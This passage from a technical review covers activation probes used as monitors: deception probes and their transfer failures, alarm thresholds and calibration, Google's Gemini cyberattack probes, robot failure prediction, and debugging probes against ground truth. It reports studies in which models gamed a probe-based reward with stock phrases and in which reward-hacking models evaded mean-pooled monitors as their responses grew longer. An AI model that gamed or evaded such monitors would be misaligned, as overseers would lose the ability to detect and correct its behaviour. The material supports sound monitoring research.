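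FIBS is the best counterexample, since its probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. But the training sets of every size drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding families helps. Training on one, five and 28 families, with the total number of transcripts held constant, would test that directly.

Another explanation is that models represent different kinds of lie along different directions, so no single linear probe can detect them all. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, one direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal. In *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared a universal probe with probes matched to types of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. The universal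 probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 and the matched probes by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each type after seeing the results. Their synthetic tests suggest that a builder who knew the type in advance could achieve it, but someone monitoring a model usually doesn't know which type to expect.

The Security Institute's control experiment also supports this explanation. The Apollo probe worked on prompted trivia lies but failed on prompted gender lies, even though the Did-You-Lie probe could detect them. The Did-You-Lie probe's success makes it unlikely that most of the gender labels were wrong.

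In other cases, wrong labels could explain much of the apparent failure to transfer. In one category that Hopkins and colleagues tested, the review changed 46% of the labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check a published dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B seems to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with something harmful. The checking model's labels differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all of those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on that dataset, which would be hard to distinguish from failed transfer. But rewording a lie doesn't make it honest, so wrong labels can't explain why performance collapses when the style changes.

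Labels can also be correct and still leave open what the probe should learn. In Jayabahu's game, let *z* be the secret bit and *a* the answer that the task prescribes. With an ally, *a* = *z* in every case, so the labels for the two are identical. With a rival, *a* = 1 − *z*, so any ranking that is right about one is wrong about the other:

AUROC for *z* + AUROC for *a* = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it always lied to the rival. On those conversations, a probe fitted on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

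The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the separated labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Still, the experiment shows that a score far below 0.5 does not prove that the information is gone. A builder who trains only on cooperative conversations should add some labelled cases in which the truth and the expected answer differ.

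## Setting thresholds and using the probe at action time

A live probe outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high that score must be before the system stops, asks for help or refuses a request. When true cases are rare, even a probe with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose a probe monitors 1,000,000 steps, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches 900 harmful steps and raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless steps, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct, so a balanced test would not reveal this problem.

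Let π be the share of true cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an alarm is right = π/(1 − π) × *d*/*f*.

The odds start at 1 to 999, and an alarm multiplies them by 90, which gives about 1 to 11. For half of the alarms to be right, *d*/*f* would have to be 999, which means a false-alarm rate of 0.09% at a detection rate of 90%. A builder would need about 3,300 harmless cases with no false alarms to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.09%.

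Adding a second check is often easier than improving the probe that much. If the check keeps 95% of the hits and 2% of the false alarms, 855 hits and about 200 false alarms remain, so 81% of the alarms are right, but another 45 cases are missed. This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If both react to the same misleading cues, the second might keep 30% of the false alarms, and only 22% of the remaining alarms would be right. A builder should therefore measure the second check on cases that the first has flagged rather than on ordinary ones.

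### What a score of 0.8 should mean

A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

To check calibration, a builder sorts held-out cases into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of true cases. If 200 cases have an average score of 0.8 and only 110 of them are true, the probe is overconfident in that range. A common summary is the average gap, weighted by group size:

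Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |average score in group *b* − share of true cases in group *b*|.

Miscalibration is usually easy to repair. If *s* is the sum the probe passes to σ, the builder can fit two numbers, *a* and *c*, on held-out cases so that σ(*as* + *c*) matches the observed frequencies. As long as *a* is positive, the ranking of cases stays the same.

This repair works only if the held-out cases have the same share of true cases as real use, and they rarely do. For example, about 62% of the inputs that Kramár and colleagues used to train their probes for Google's Gemini were attacks, while real users seldom send any. The builder can correct for a known difference:

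log-odds in use = log-odds from the probe − log(π₁/(1 − π₁)) + log(π₂/(1 − π₂)),

where π₁ is the share of true cases in the calibration data and π₂ the share in use. With balanced calibration data, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is true in use, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of 0.4%. The correction assumes that only the share has changed, and that true and harmless cases otherwise look the same as before.

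### From costs to a threshold

With a calibrated probability *p*, the threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Flagging a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p* × *C*(miss) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm),

which is the same as

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

If a needless stop wastes one minute of a robot's time and a failure wastes nineteen, the robot should stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%. Most stops near that threshold will be unnecessary, but stopping still loses less time on average than continuing.

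A builder who doesn't trust the probabilities can try many thresholds on held-out cases and choose the one with the lowest average cost,

*C*(miss) × π(1 − *d*) + *C*(false alarm) × (1 − π)*f*,

with π set to the share expected in use. This needs only the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold.

### Conformal thresholds

Sometimes nobody can put a price on the errors, but the operator knows what false-alarm rate is tolerable. Conformal methods turn that rate into a threshold without requiring calibrated scores. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a simple version for robots. The builder collects *n* successful attempts at a task, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th smallest of these values, where

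*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the tolerable rate. With 99 successes and α = 5%, *k* is 95. The highest score of a new success is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm during the whole attempt is therefore at most 5%, however many steps it has.

This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means the new attempt and the calibration attempts behave like random draws from the same pool. A new task or a retrained robot breaks that assumption. The method also needs enough data. With 12 successes and α = 5%, *k* would be 13, so no finite threshold qualifies.

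Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a probe that outputs random numbers gets the same guarantee as a good one. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. Across sets of 99 successes, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and it exceeds 5% a little less than half the time.

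### The Gemini probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described Google DeepMind's probes for flagging requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input, and they had to work despite both rare events and distribution shift. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, but Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short ones. To test the probes on long inputs, they placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. They also built harmless long inputs from ordinary coding requests. For comparison, the table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same inputs.

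| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long inputs | False alarms, short inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.01% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
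| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe and the plain attention probe missed most long attacks because of the dilution described earlier. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Its 3.0% miss rate is consistent with 7 misses among 231 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Kramár and colleagues chose this design after comparing test results, so its figures are slightly optimistic.

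A low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. One variant with 20 attention heads took a plain maximum over all tokens and caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe had nearly the same weighted error when trained only on short inputs.

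#### The error weights

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests. Raising the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests by one percentage point therefore counts as much as raising the miss rate on a set of attacks by ten percentage points.

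These weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of cases, so they combine how bad an error is with how often it can occur. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a weight of 5 on missed attacks and 50 on false alarms for ordinary requests would treat a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the same weights for a product with a different share of attacks would change that ratio.

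The weights also affect the result. In an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, and its false-alarm rate on long inputs was 0.4% instead of 1.2%.

#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.2% is too high for the probe to block requests by itself. If one long input in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the long inputs flagged by the selected probe would be attacks. But asking a language model about every request is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

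They therefore combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The probe classifies a case as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. Gemini classifies only the cases in between. To find good thresholds, they started by sending every case to Gemini. They then moved cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing those that added the least error per Gemini call avoided.

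Passing about 8% of cases on to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix gives the share as about 3% in one place. The gain is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers found the best setting on the test data. They also report beating Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean passing on only around 2% of cases if those cases are of average length.

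The two detectors' errors are probably not independent. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, and the selected probe flagged 7%. If the 9,990 false alarms in the opening example were all questions of this kind, and Flash kept 14% of them instead of 2%, only 38% of the remaining alarms would be correct. With the pair of thresholds, the highest-scoring cases never get a second check, so when attacks are very rare, either the upper threshold has to be extremely strict or every flagged case should go to the second stage.

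People who deliberately try to evade detection still often succeed, against the language models as well as the probes.

### Early warning in robots

A robot's failure probe has to give a correct warning before the failure happens, for example before the robot drops a cup. *SAFE* (2025) presents such a probe for vision-language-action models, designed to work on tasks with no failures in its training data. It reads the activations of the model's last layer and adds less than a millisecond per step. The researchers labelled only whole attempts, so every step of a failed attempt counted as a failure, including the steps before anything had gone wrong.

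In simulation, the simpler of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 on new attempts at familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best competing method scored 0.81 and 0.74.

That version adds up its outputs over time, so its score grows even in a successful attempt. The threshold has to rise with it:

δₜ = μₜ + *h*ₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful calibration attempts at time *t* and *h*ₜ is a margin. A conformal method sets the margin so that a new success stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. Because the calibration attempts come from familiar tasks, the guarantee doesn't extend to unseen ones.

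The AUROC figures also don't show whether the alarms came in time. The researchers computed them from each attempt's highest score, so an alarm after the failure counts as much as one before it. In the two real-robot failures they illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of its gripper.

#### Which steps to label

Podolinsky and colleagues built their probe, VLA-TuG, to give earlier warnings. They used a Gemini model to mark the moment of each failure in videos of the attempts, which cost about one cent per failed attempt. That moment is when the mistake first becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a person would take over.

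They then compared four ways of labelling the steps of failed attempts. Steps in successful attempts always got the label 0. The score is the share of failures that the probe flags in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging attempts at random at the start would score 20.

| Labels before the failure | Labels after it | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
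| All 1 (VLA-TuG) | Left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| 1 in the last 2.4 seconds, 0 earlier | Left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| 1 in the last 2.4 seconds, 0 earlier | 1 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| All 1 (*SAFE*) | 1 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |

The first and last rows differ only in what happens to the steps after the failure. Leaving those steps out raised the score on new skills from 21.6 to 39.0. Once a bowl is lying on the floor, the activations probably make the failure obvious. A probe trained on such steps can reduce its training error by learning to recognise failures that have already happened, which doesn't help it recognise an attempt that is about to fail. Podolinsky and colleagues left the later steps out instead of labelling them 0 because a 0 would have taught the probe that a visibly failed attempt was a success.

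In a smaller set of ten tasks, the labels made less difference. For one of the two robot models tested, *SAFE*'s labels did slightly better on unseen tasks, though the results varied widely between runs.

Labelling every step before the failure as 1 can teach the probe to flag difficult tasks from the first step, before anything has gone wrong, and such a flag counts as early detection. Because the scores in the table pool different tasks, part of this labelling's advantage over the 2.4-second labels may come from predicting task difficulty, as with the language-model agents discussed earlier.

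VLA-TuG's lead over *SAFE* also depends on how unfamiliar the task is. On new skills, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the recurrent version of *SAFE* scored 30.1. On new tasks that used familiar skills, they scored 40.2 and 40.4. On a real robot, they scored 25.8 and 25.1, not far above random flagging.

#### Bounding both kinds of error

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only, but an operator also needs to know how many failures the probe will catch in time. Podolinsky and colleagues used a method called Learn-then-Test to bound both rates at once. They wanted thresholds that satisfy

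false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β

with at least 90% confidence. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, they tested the hypothesis that it violates one of the two limits, and kept the threshold only if the calibration data clearly contradicted that hypothesis. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

The test is strict because it has to allow for chance variation in the calibration data and for the number of candidates. For example, with 80 successful calibration attempts and α = 20%, a threshold passes only if it flags at most 6 of them, or 7.5%.

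Podolinsky and colleagues ran the method 14 times with different training data and held-out tasks. In every run that returned a threshold, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. The table shows the share of those runs in which they held on unseen tasks.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection minimum | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Early-detection minimum held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
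| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

These percentages are rough because 86% is six of seven runs, and some runs shared the same unseen tasks. As with conformal thresholds, no guarantee applies to unseen tasks.

With the same probe and false-alarm limits, a simple conformal threshold met the limit in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues treat the familiar-task results as a false sense of safety. But a conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so a single run should often exceed the limit slightly.

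Much of the advantage of Learn-then-Test comes from choosing stricter thresholds. With a 20% limit, its thresholds gave 15.5% false alarms and 37% early detection on unseen tasks. The simpler conformal method gave 15.6% and 35% with a 10% limit, so an operator could get similar behaviour from it by setting a lower limit. However, the conformal method can't bound missed failures or return no threshold when the data don't support the requested rates.

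The two limits also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are right:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With limits of α = 20% and β = 35%, Podolinsky and colleagues get a guarantee of 71%. This guarantee depends on how often the robot fails, and about 58% of the attempts in their data were failures. For a robot that fails 5% of the time, the same limits guarantee only 8%.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which can help in choosing a response. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bowl in the left compartment of a rack but was heading for the right-hand one. After the alarm, a simple program paused the robot and nudged its gripper to the left, and the robot then finished the task. Podolinsky and colleagues show only a few such examples and did not measure how often the corrections work. Measuring this takes care, because when a correction works, the task succeeds and a justified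 alarm looks like a false one.

### Using the estimate as a training reward

An operator can also feed the probe's estimate back into training by rewarding the system for a high score. This can make the system much worse, even if the probe can tell good answers from bad ones, as Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford.

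The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, into an equation that gives a target. A program checks the answers exactly, and its result served as the reward for reinforcement learning. After 100 training steps, a linear probe on the token that ends the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer that followed would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98.

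The probe worked well when it only chose among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. With a threshold of 0.86, the model answered about half of the problems and got 98% of those right. The average score was also within 0.4 percentage points of the model's overall accuracy, but this is weak evidence of calibration for rare events, because more than half of the answers were correct.

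Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker's reward with the probe's score for another 100 steps. The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. The checker's score stayed roughly level for about 30 steps, then dropped. In a second run, they started from the model before any reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

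#### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

In the probe's training data, correct answers tended to share a style of reasoning, with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase. Before training on the probe's score, 15% of the answers contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every answer contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. On one problem, the model wrote that it would analyse the numbers step by step and then used the number 97 twice.

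This can happen even when the probe's AUROC is high. Suppose 90% of a model's correct answers contain a certain phrase, but only 5% of its wrong ones do. A probe that detects only the phrase has an AUROC of 0.925. If the probe's score becomes the reward, the model can get the maximum reward by always writing the phrase, without solving any problems.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks answers the system gave before training. Training the system to raise the probe's score makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the probe wrongly scores highly, so the distribution shifts towards the probe's errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers exploits the same errors, but much less, because all 16 still come from the system's usual behaviour.

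Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that training also gave the probe's direction a causal role. Before training, steering along it had no more effect than steering in a random direction, but afterwards it raised accuracy by 8 points more than random steering at one of three strengths. With about 100 cases per condition, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the evidence for the stock phrases is much stronger.

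#### Limiting the probe's influence

One safeguard is to multiply the probe's score by the checker's. The checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe score can't earn it a high reward. Another is to let the probe choose which four of eight attempts the model learns from, while the checker still sets the reward. Neither design caused a collapse in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiments, but the accuracy gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points over ordinary training were not statistically significant under their stricter test. Both designs also need a checker, and developers have the most reason to use a probe as a reward when they don't have a checker. The experiments cover one small model and one task, so they show that the collapse can happen but don't establish how often it does.

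*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a different safeguard for a model that learns to write training tasks. The probe reads the activations of a separate, frozen model as it processes each task, so the task writer can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still write tasks that fool the probe, so each task must pass a validity check before the probe's score counts. The paper also points out that a good predictor can fail as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently produces, because the model then has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore check, before training starts, how much the reward varies.

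Training can also undermine a probe that serves as a monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses probes to detect models that exploit flaws in their reward, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on held-out data. In early experiments, the models' responses grew longer during training and easily evaded mean-pooled and last-token probes. The researchers switched to an attention-based design from Kramár and colleagues, which was less sensitive to length. Because a threshold chosen at the start may no longer give the intended error rates, anyone who monitors a system during training should keep labelling fresh samples and measuring the rates of false alarms and misses on them.

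## Comparing the probe with ground truth to find bugs

The true value of *z* often becomes available after the system has acted, in a game log, a failed task or a human review. If the probe's estimate disagrees with this value, the probe may be weak, but it's also possible that the label is wrong, the logging has a mistake or the system never computed *z*. Each cause needs a different fix, so the builder has to find the cause before changing anything.

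### From log to repair

1. At every action, log the probe's estimate, the internal state, the system's inputs and action, the time, and the versions of the system and the probe.
2. When the truth arrives, join it to the log by episode and step.
3. Rank the disagreements by the probe's confidence and the cost of the error.
4. Watch the worst ones in a replay with the estimate shown beside it, as on the map display for OpenAI Five.
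5. Draw a random sample of all disagreements and diagnose each one.
6. Repair the most damaging cause and test again on cases logged after the repair.

Without the version numbers, a builder might apply a new probe to an old state and record disagreements that never happened. Storage is rarely a problem for small networks. The rummy network's 256 numbers take about a kilobyte per decision, so 10,000 decisions take about 10 megabytes. For a language model, storing the exact tokens is enough.

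A simple ranking multiplies the cost of the error by the probe's surprise:

priority = cost × −log₂ *p*(true value).

If the probe gave the true value a probability of 0.02, the surprise is 5.6 bits. At a probability of 0.4 the surprise is 1.3 bits, but that error would still rank above the first if it were five times as harmful.

The ranked list is good for finding serious bugs quickly, but estimating how common each cause is requires the random sample. A good probe is rarely both confident and wrong, so wrong labels tend to be overrepresented at the top of the list.

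The cases used to diagnose a bug can't also show that the repair worked, because the builder chose the repair to fit them. They are still useful for checking that the bug doesn't return in later versions.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Check the source, such as the game record or video | Correct the label |
| Wrong time alignment | Shift the labels by a step and compare again | Fix the join |
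| Truth not inferable | The exact posterior, or a strong predictor on the observations, is wrong too | Give the system more information, or accept the error |
| System failed to infer it | That predictor succeeds, but fresh probes fail | Change the system or its training |
| Probe missed it | A fresh probe on the same state succeeds | Retrain or replace the probe |
| Unfamiliar input | The state lies far from the training data | Collect similar cases and retrain |

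The label and the timing need checking first, because the other tests also compare an estimate with the recorded truth. Timing is best tested on many cases at once, since a single disagreement can vanish by chance when the labels move. If shifting every label by one step cuts the disagreement rate from 6% to 3%, the labels are probably joined to the wrong steps. If only one of several machines has a slow clock, the builder has to repeat the test for each machine to find the fault.

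In the Kuhn poker example, a perfect probe gives the king a 75% chance after every bet, so its best guess is wrong whenever the opponent has bluffed. The builder should therefore compare the probe's probability with the posterior as well as with the actual card. Estimates of 75% and 99% both lead to the same guess, but only the 99% estimate is overconfident and needs fixing.

When nobody can calculate the posterior, the builder has to use a strong predictor instead. The predictor's failure is weaker evidence that the answer was unavailable, because a better predictor might have succeeded. Sometimes the builder can check this directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a model that answers questions about world events from news articles in its prompt. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they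 didn't. Better article search would probably fix more of the errors in the second case than a better probe or more reasoning would.

A fresh probe can also be right by luck. For a yes-or-no quantity, a probe that guesses at random will correct about half of the old probe's errors. It is safer to train several fresh probes without the case in question and count a success only when nearly all of them get that case right.

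Unfamiliar input can make both the system and the probe miss *z*, so it overlaps with the other causes. The Mahalanobis distance, used earlier for robots, can measure how unfamiliar an input is. A builder can record this distance for each case and check whether the misses cluster far from the training data.

Disagreements between the probe and ground truth don't reveal cases where the probe is right but the system still acts wrongly, as when language models chose worse moves than their decoded beliefs supported. For example, the rummy probe might correctly indicate that the opponent holds two sevens, yet the agent discards a third. To find such cases, the builder computes the expected payoff of each action under the probe's estimate and lists the steps where the chosen action's payoff is far below the best one's. The final result of the game is a poor guide to whether a discard was good,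 since a player can lose after a good discard or win after a bad one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a probe makes a yes-or-no estimate at each of 10,000 steps, and 600 of its estimates disagree with the recorded truth, an error rate of 6%. The builder draws 150 of the disagreements at random and diagnoses them, so each sampled case represents four disagreements.

| Cause | In the sample | Estimate for all 600 | Share of all steps |
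|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 30 | 120 | 1.20% |
| Wrong timing | 15 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Truth not inferable | 60 | 240 | 2.40% |
| System missed it | 27 | 108 | 1.08% |
| Probe missed it | 18 | 72 | 0.72% |

In the 180 cases with label or timing errors, the probe was right and the record was wrong. Removing them leaves 420 errors, or 4.2% of steps. No predictor given the same observations could have avoided 240 of these. A perfect probe on the existing system would fix only 72, so training a larger probe could fix at most 12% of the original disagreements.

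With 150 cases, the estimates are rough. The 95% range for the corrected error rate is about 3.8% to 4.6%, and the number of probe misses could be from about 45 to 99. These ranges assume the cases are independent. If one wrongly recorded hand causes disagreements at 20 successive steps, the sample contains less information than 150 independent cases would, and the builder should calculate the ranges by resampling whole games.

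### Why agreements need checking too

So far the builder has checked only disagreements, and each correction has changed a case from wrong to right, which can only lower the error rate. The remaining 9,400 steps may include some where the label and the probe are wrong in the same way. This is likely if the probe was trained on labels with the same mistake.

Suppose the builder checks 300 random agreements and finds three such cases. That 1% rate implies 94 cases among all 9,400 agreements, which raises the error rate from 4.2% to 5.1%. Three cases in 300 are consistent with a true rate of 0.2% to 2.9%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4.4% to 6.9%. The agreements contribute more uncertainty than the disagreements because there are so many of them.

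An audit of RVL-CDIP, a popular document-classification dataset, shows how many labels can be wrong even where a probe agrees with them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages, which are sorted into 16 categories such as letter and invoice, and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong.

The best published model's predictions differ from only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong as often as labels in the whole dataset, checking these mismatches would reveal at most about one in nine of the wrong labels, because the model reproduces the rest. Larson and Leach also found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which probably makes the wrong labels easier to reproduce.

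The research organisation METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 8,229 unreviewed agent runs that were presumed benign because no problem had been found in them. Based on a sample of runs that people had reviewed, METR expected about 6% of these labels, or some 490, to be wrong.

A disagreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two more judges review 120 steps that a monitor had flagged but that were labeled benign, and neither judge overturned any of the labels.

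#### Finding label errors automatically

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) develops a method that uses a predictor's probabilities to find probable label errors. The method needs only the given labels and out-of-sample predictions, as *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains. The predictions must be out-of-sample because a predictor trained on a mislabelled case may have memorised the wrong label. Estimates logged in live use are out-of-sample because the probe made them before the true values were known.

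The method first sets a threshold for each class *j*:

*t*ⱼ = the average predicted probability of *j* among cases labelled *j*.

A case with a different label is suspect if its predicted probability of *j* is at least *t*ⱼ, the average for cases labelled *j*. If several classes meet their thresholds, the most probable one counts. For example, if cases labelled "lie" get an average lie probability of 0.6, a case labelled "honest" with a lie probability of 0.7 is suspect, although a fixed threshold of 0.9 would have missed it. Separate thresholds allow for a probe that is less confident about one class than another. Counting the suspects for each pair of labels estimates how often one class is mistaken for another.

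Northcutt and Jiang found several errors in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed error-free. They also estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in the ImageNet collection were labeled "projectile", a broader class.

Looking for label errors where predictions and labels differ can fail in several ways. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but real annotators often make more mistakes on certain kinds of case, such as obscure names that a web search can't confirm. Noisy predictions can also mislead it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the predicted probability of the true class may fall below the threshold for that class, or the probability of a wrong class may exceed its threshold. People therefore have to check the suspected errors before anyone changes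 a label. And because the method starts from disagreements, it can't replace a random check of the cases where predictions and labels agree.

### Missing and altered outcomes

When an alarm leads to a rescue, the log records a success, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

In another invented example, a probe raises 100 alarms. Operators step in after 80 of them, and 70 of those attempts succeed. Of the 20 attempts they leave alone, 15 fail. If every success counts as a false alarm, only 25 of the 100 alarms were right. Using only the attempts the operators left alone, the estimate is 75%. That estimate is fair only if they chose those attempts at random. If they ignored the alarms that looked harmless, the true share is probably higher.

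The log should record every intervention, because an intervention can prevent the failure that the probe predicted. Where failures do little harm, the builder can ignore a small random share of alarms and judge the probe on those. Where failures do more harm, a simulator can sometimes show what would have happened without the intervention.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restored saved simulator states from a robot's attempts and let the robot model continue from each one several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates how recoverable the state is. They used this to find the point of no return, after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeds 10%. To check whether an alarm that led to a rescue was justified, the builder could likewise restore the state at the moment of the alarm and run the robot several times without help.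 If seven of ten runs fail, the alarm was justified, whatever outcome the log records. The technique would also label narrow escapes more fairly, such as that of the OpenAI Five hero that survived after its death was predicted.

Rogers and colleagues tested a failure predictor for the robot model OpenVLA, which succeeded in 51.6% of 500 attempts at ten tasks. On 95 held-out attempts, they counted a warning as useful only if it came before the point of no return.

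| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with an alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

The point of no return applies to this robot model acting alone, so a person might still be able to save an attempt after that point.

Ground truth is sometimes unavailable. In poker, a player who folds usually doesn't see the opponent's card. If an agent folds whenever the probe predicts a king and calls otherwise, the log contains the opponent's card only for hands in which the probe predicted a jack. Comparing the probe with the log therefore can't reveal the hands in which it wrongly predicted a king. A company that reviews only flagged requests has a similar problem, because it finds false alarms but not misses.

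Reviewers can correct for this by finding the ground truth for a random share of each kind of case and weighting each case by the inverse of its probability of being checked. If they read every flagged request and a random 1% of the rest, each attack they find among the unflagged requests counts as 100 attacks.

### Prediction errors in a Kalman filter

Control engineers can rarely observe the true state of a machine, so they check their estimates against the next sensor reading instead. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, a state observer that sets the strength of its corrections from the expected amount of noise. At each step, it predicts the sensor readings *y*, and the prediction error, which engineers call the innovation, is

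ν = *y* − *Cŝ*.

The filter also computes *S*, the covariance that ν should have. The engineer then calculates

*D* = νᵀ*S*⁻¹ν.

With a single sensor, *D* is the squared error divided by its expected variance. If the filter models the machine and its noise correctly, *D* follows a chi-square distribution whose average is *m*, the number of readings per step. A higher average means the filter is overconfident or something has broken.

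Successive errors should also be uncorrelated. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) explains that the filter has then extracted all the information in the data, leaving only random noise. The check on *D* needs no ground truth, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out, but it relies on consistent estimates.

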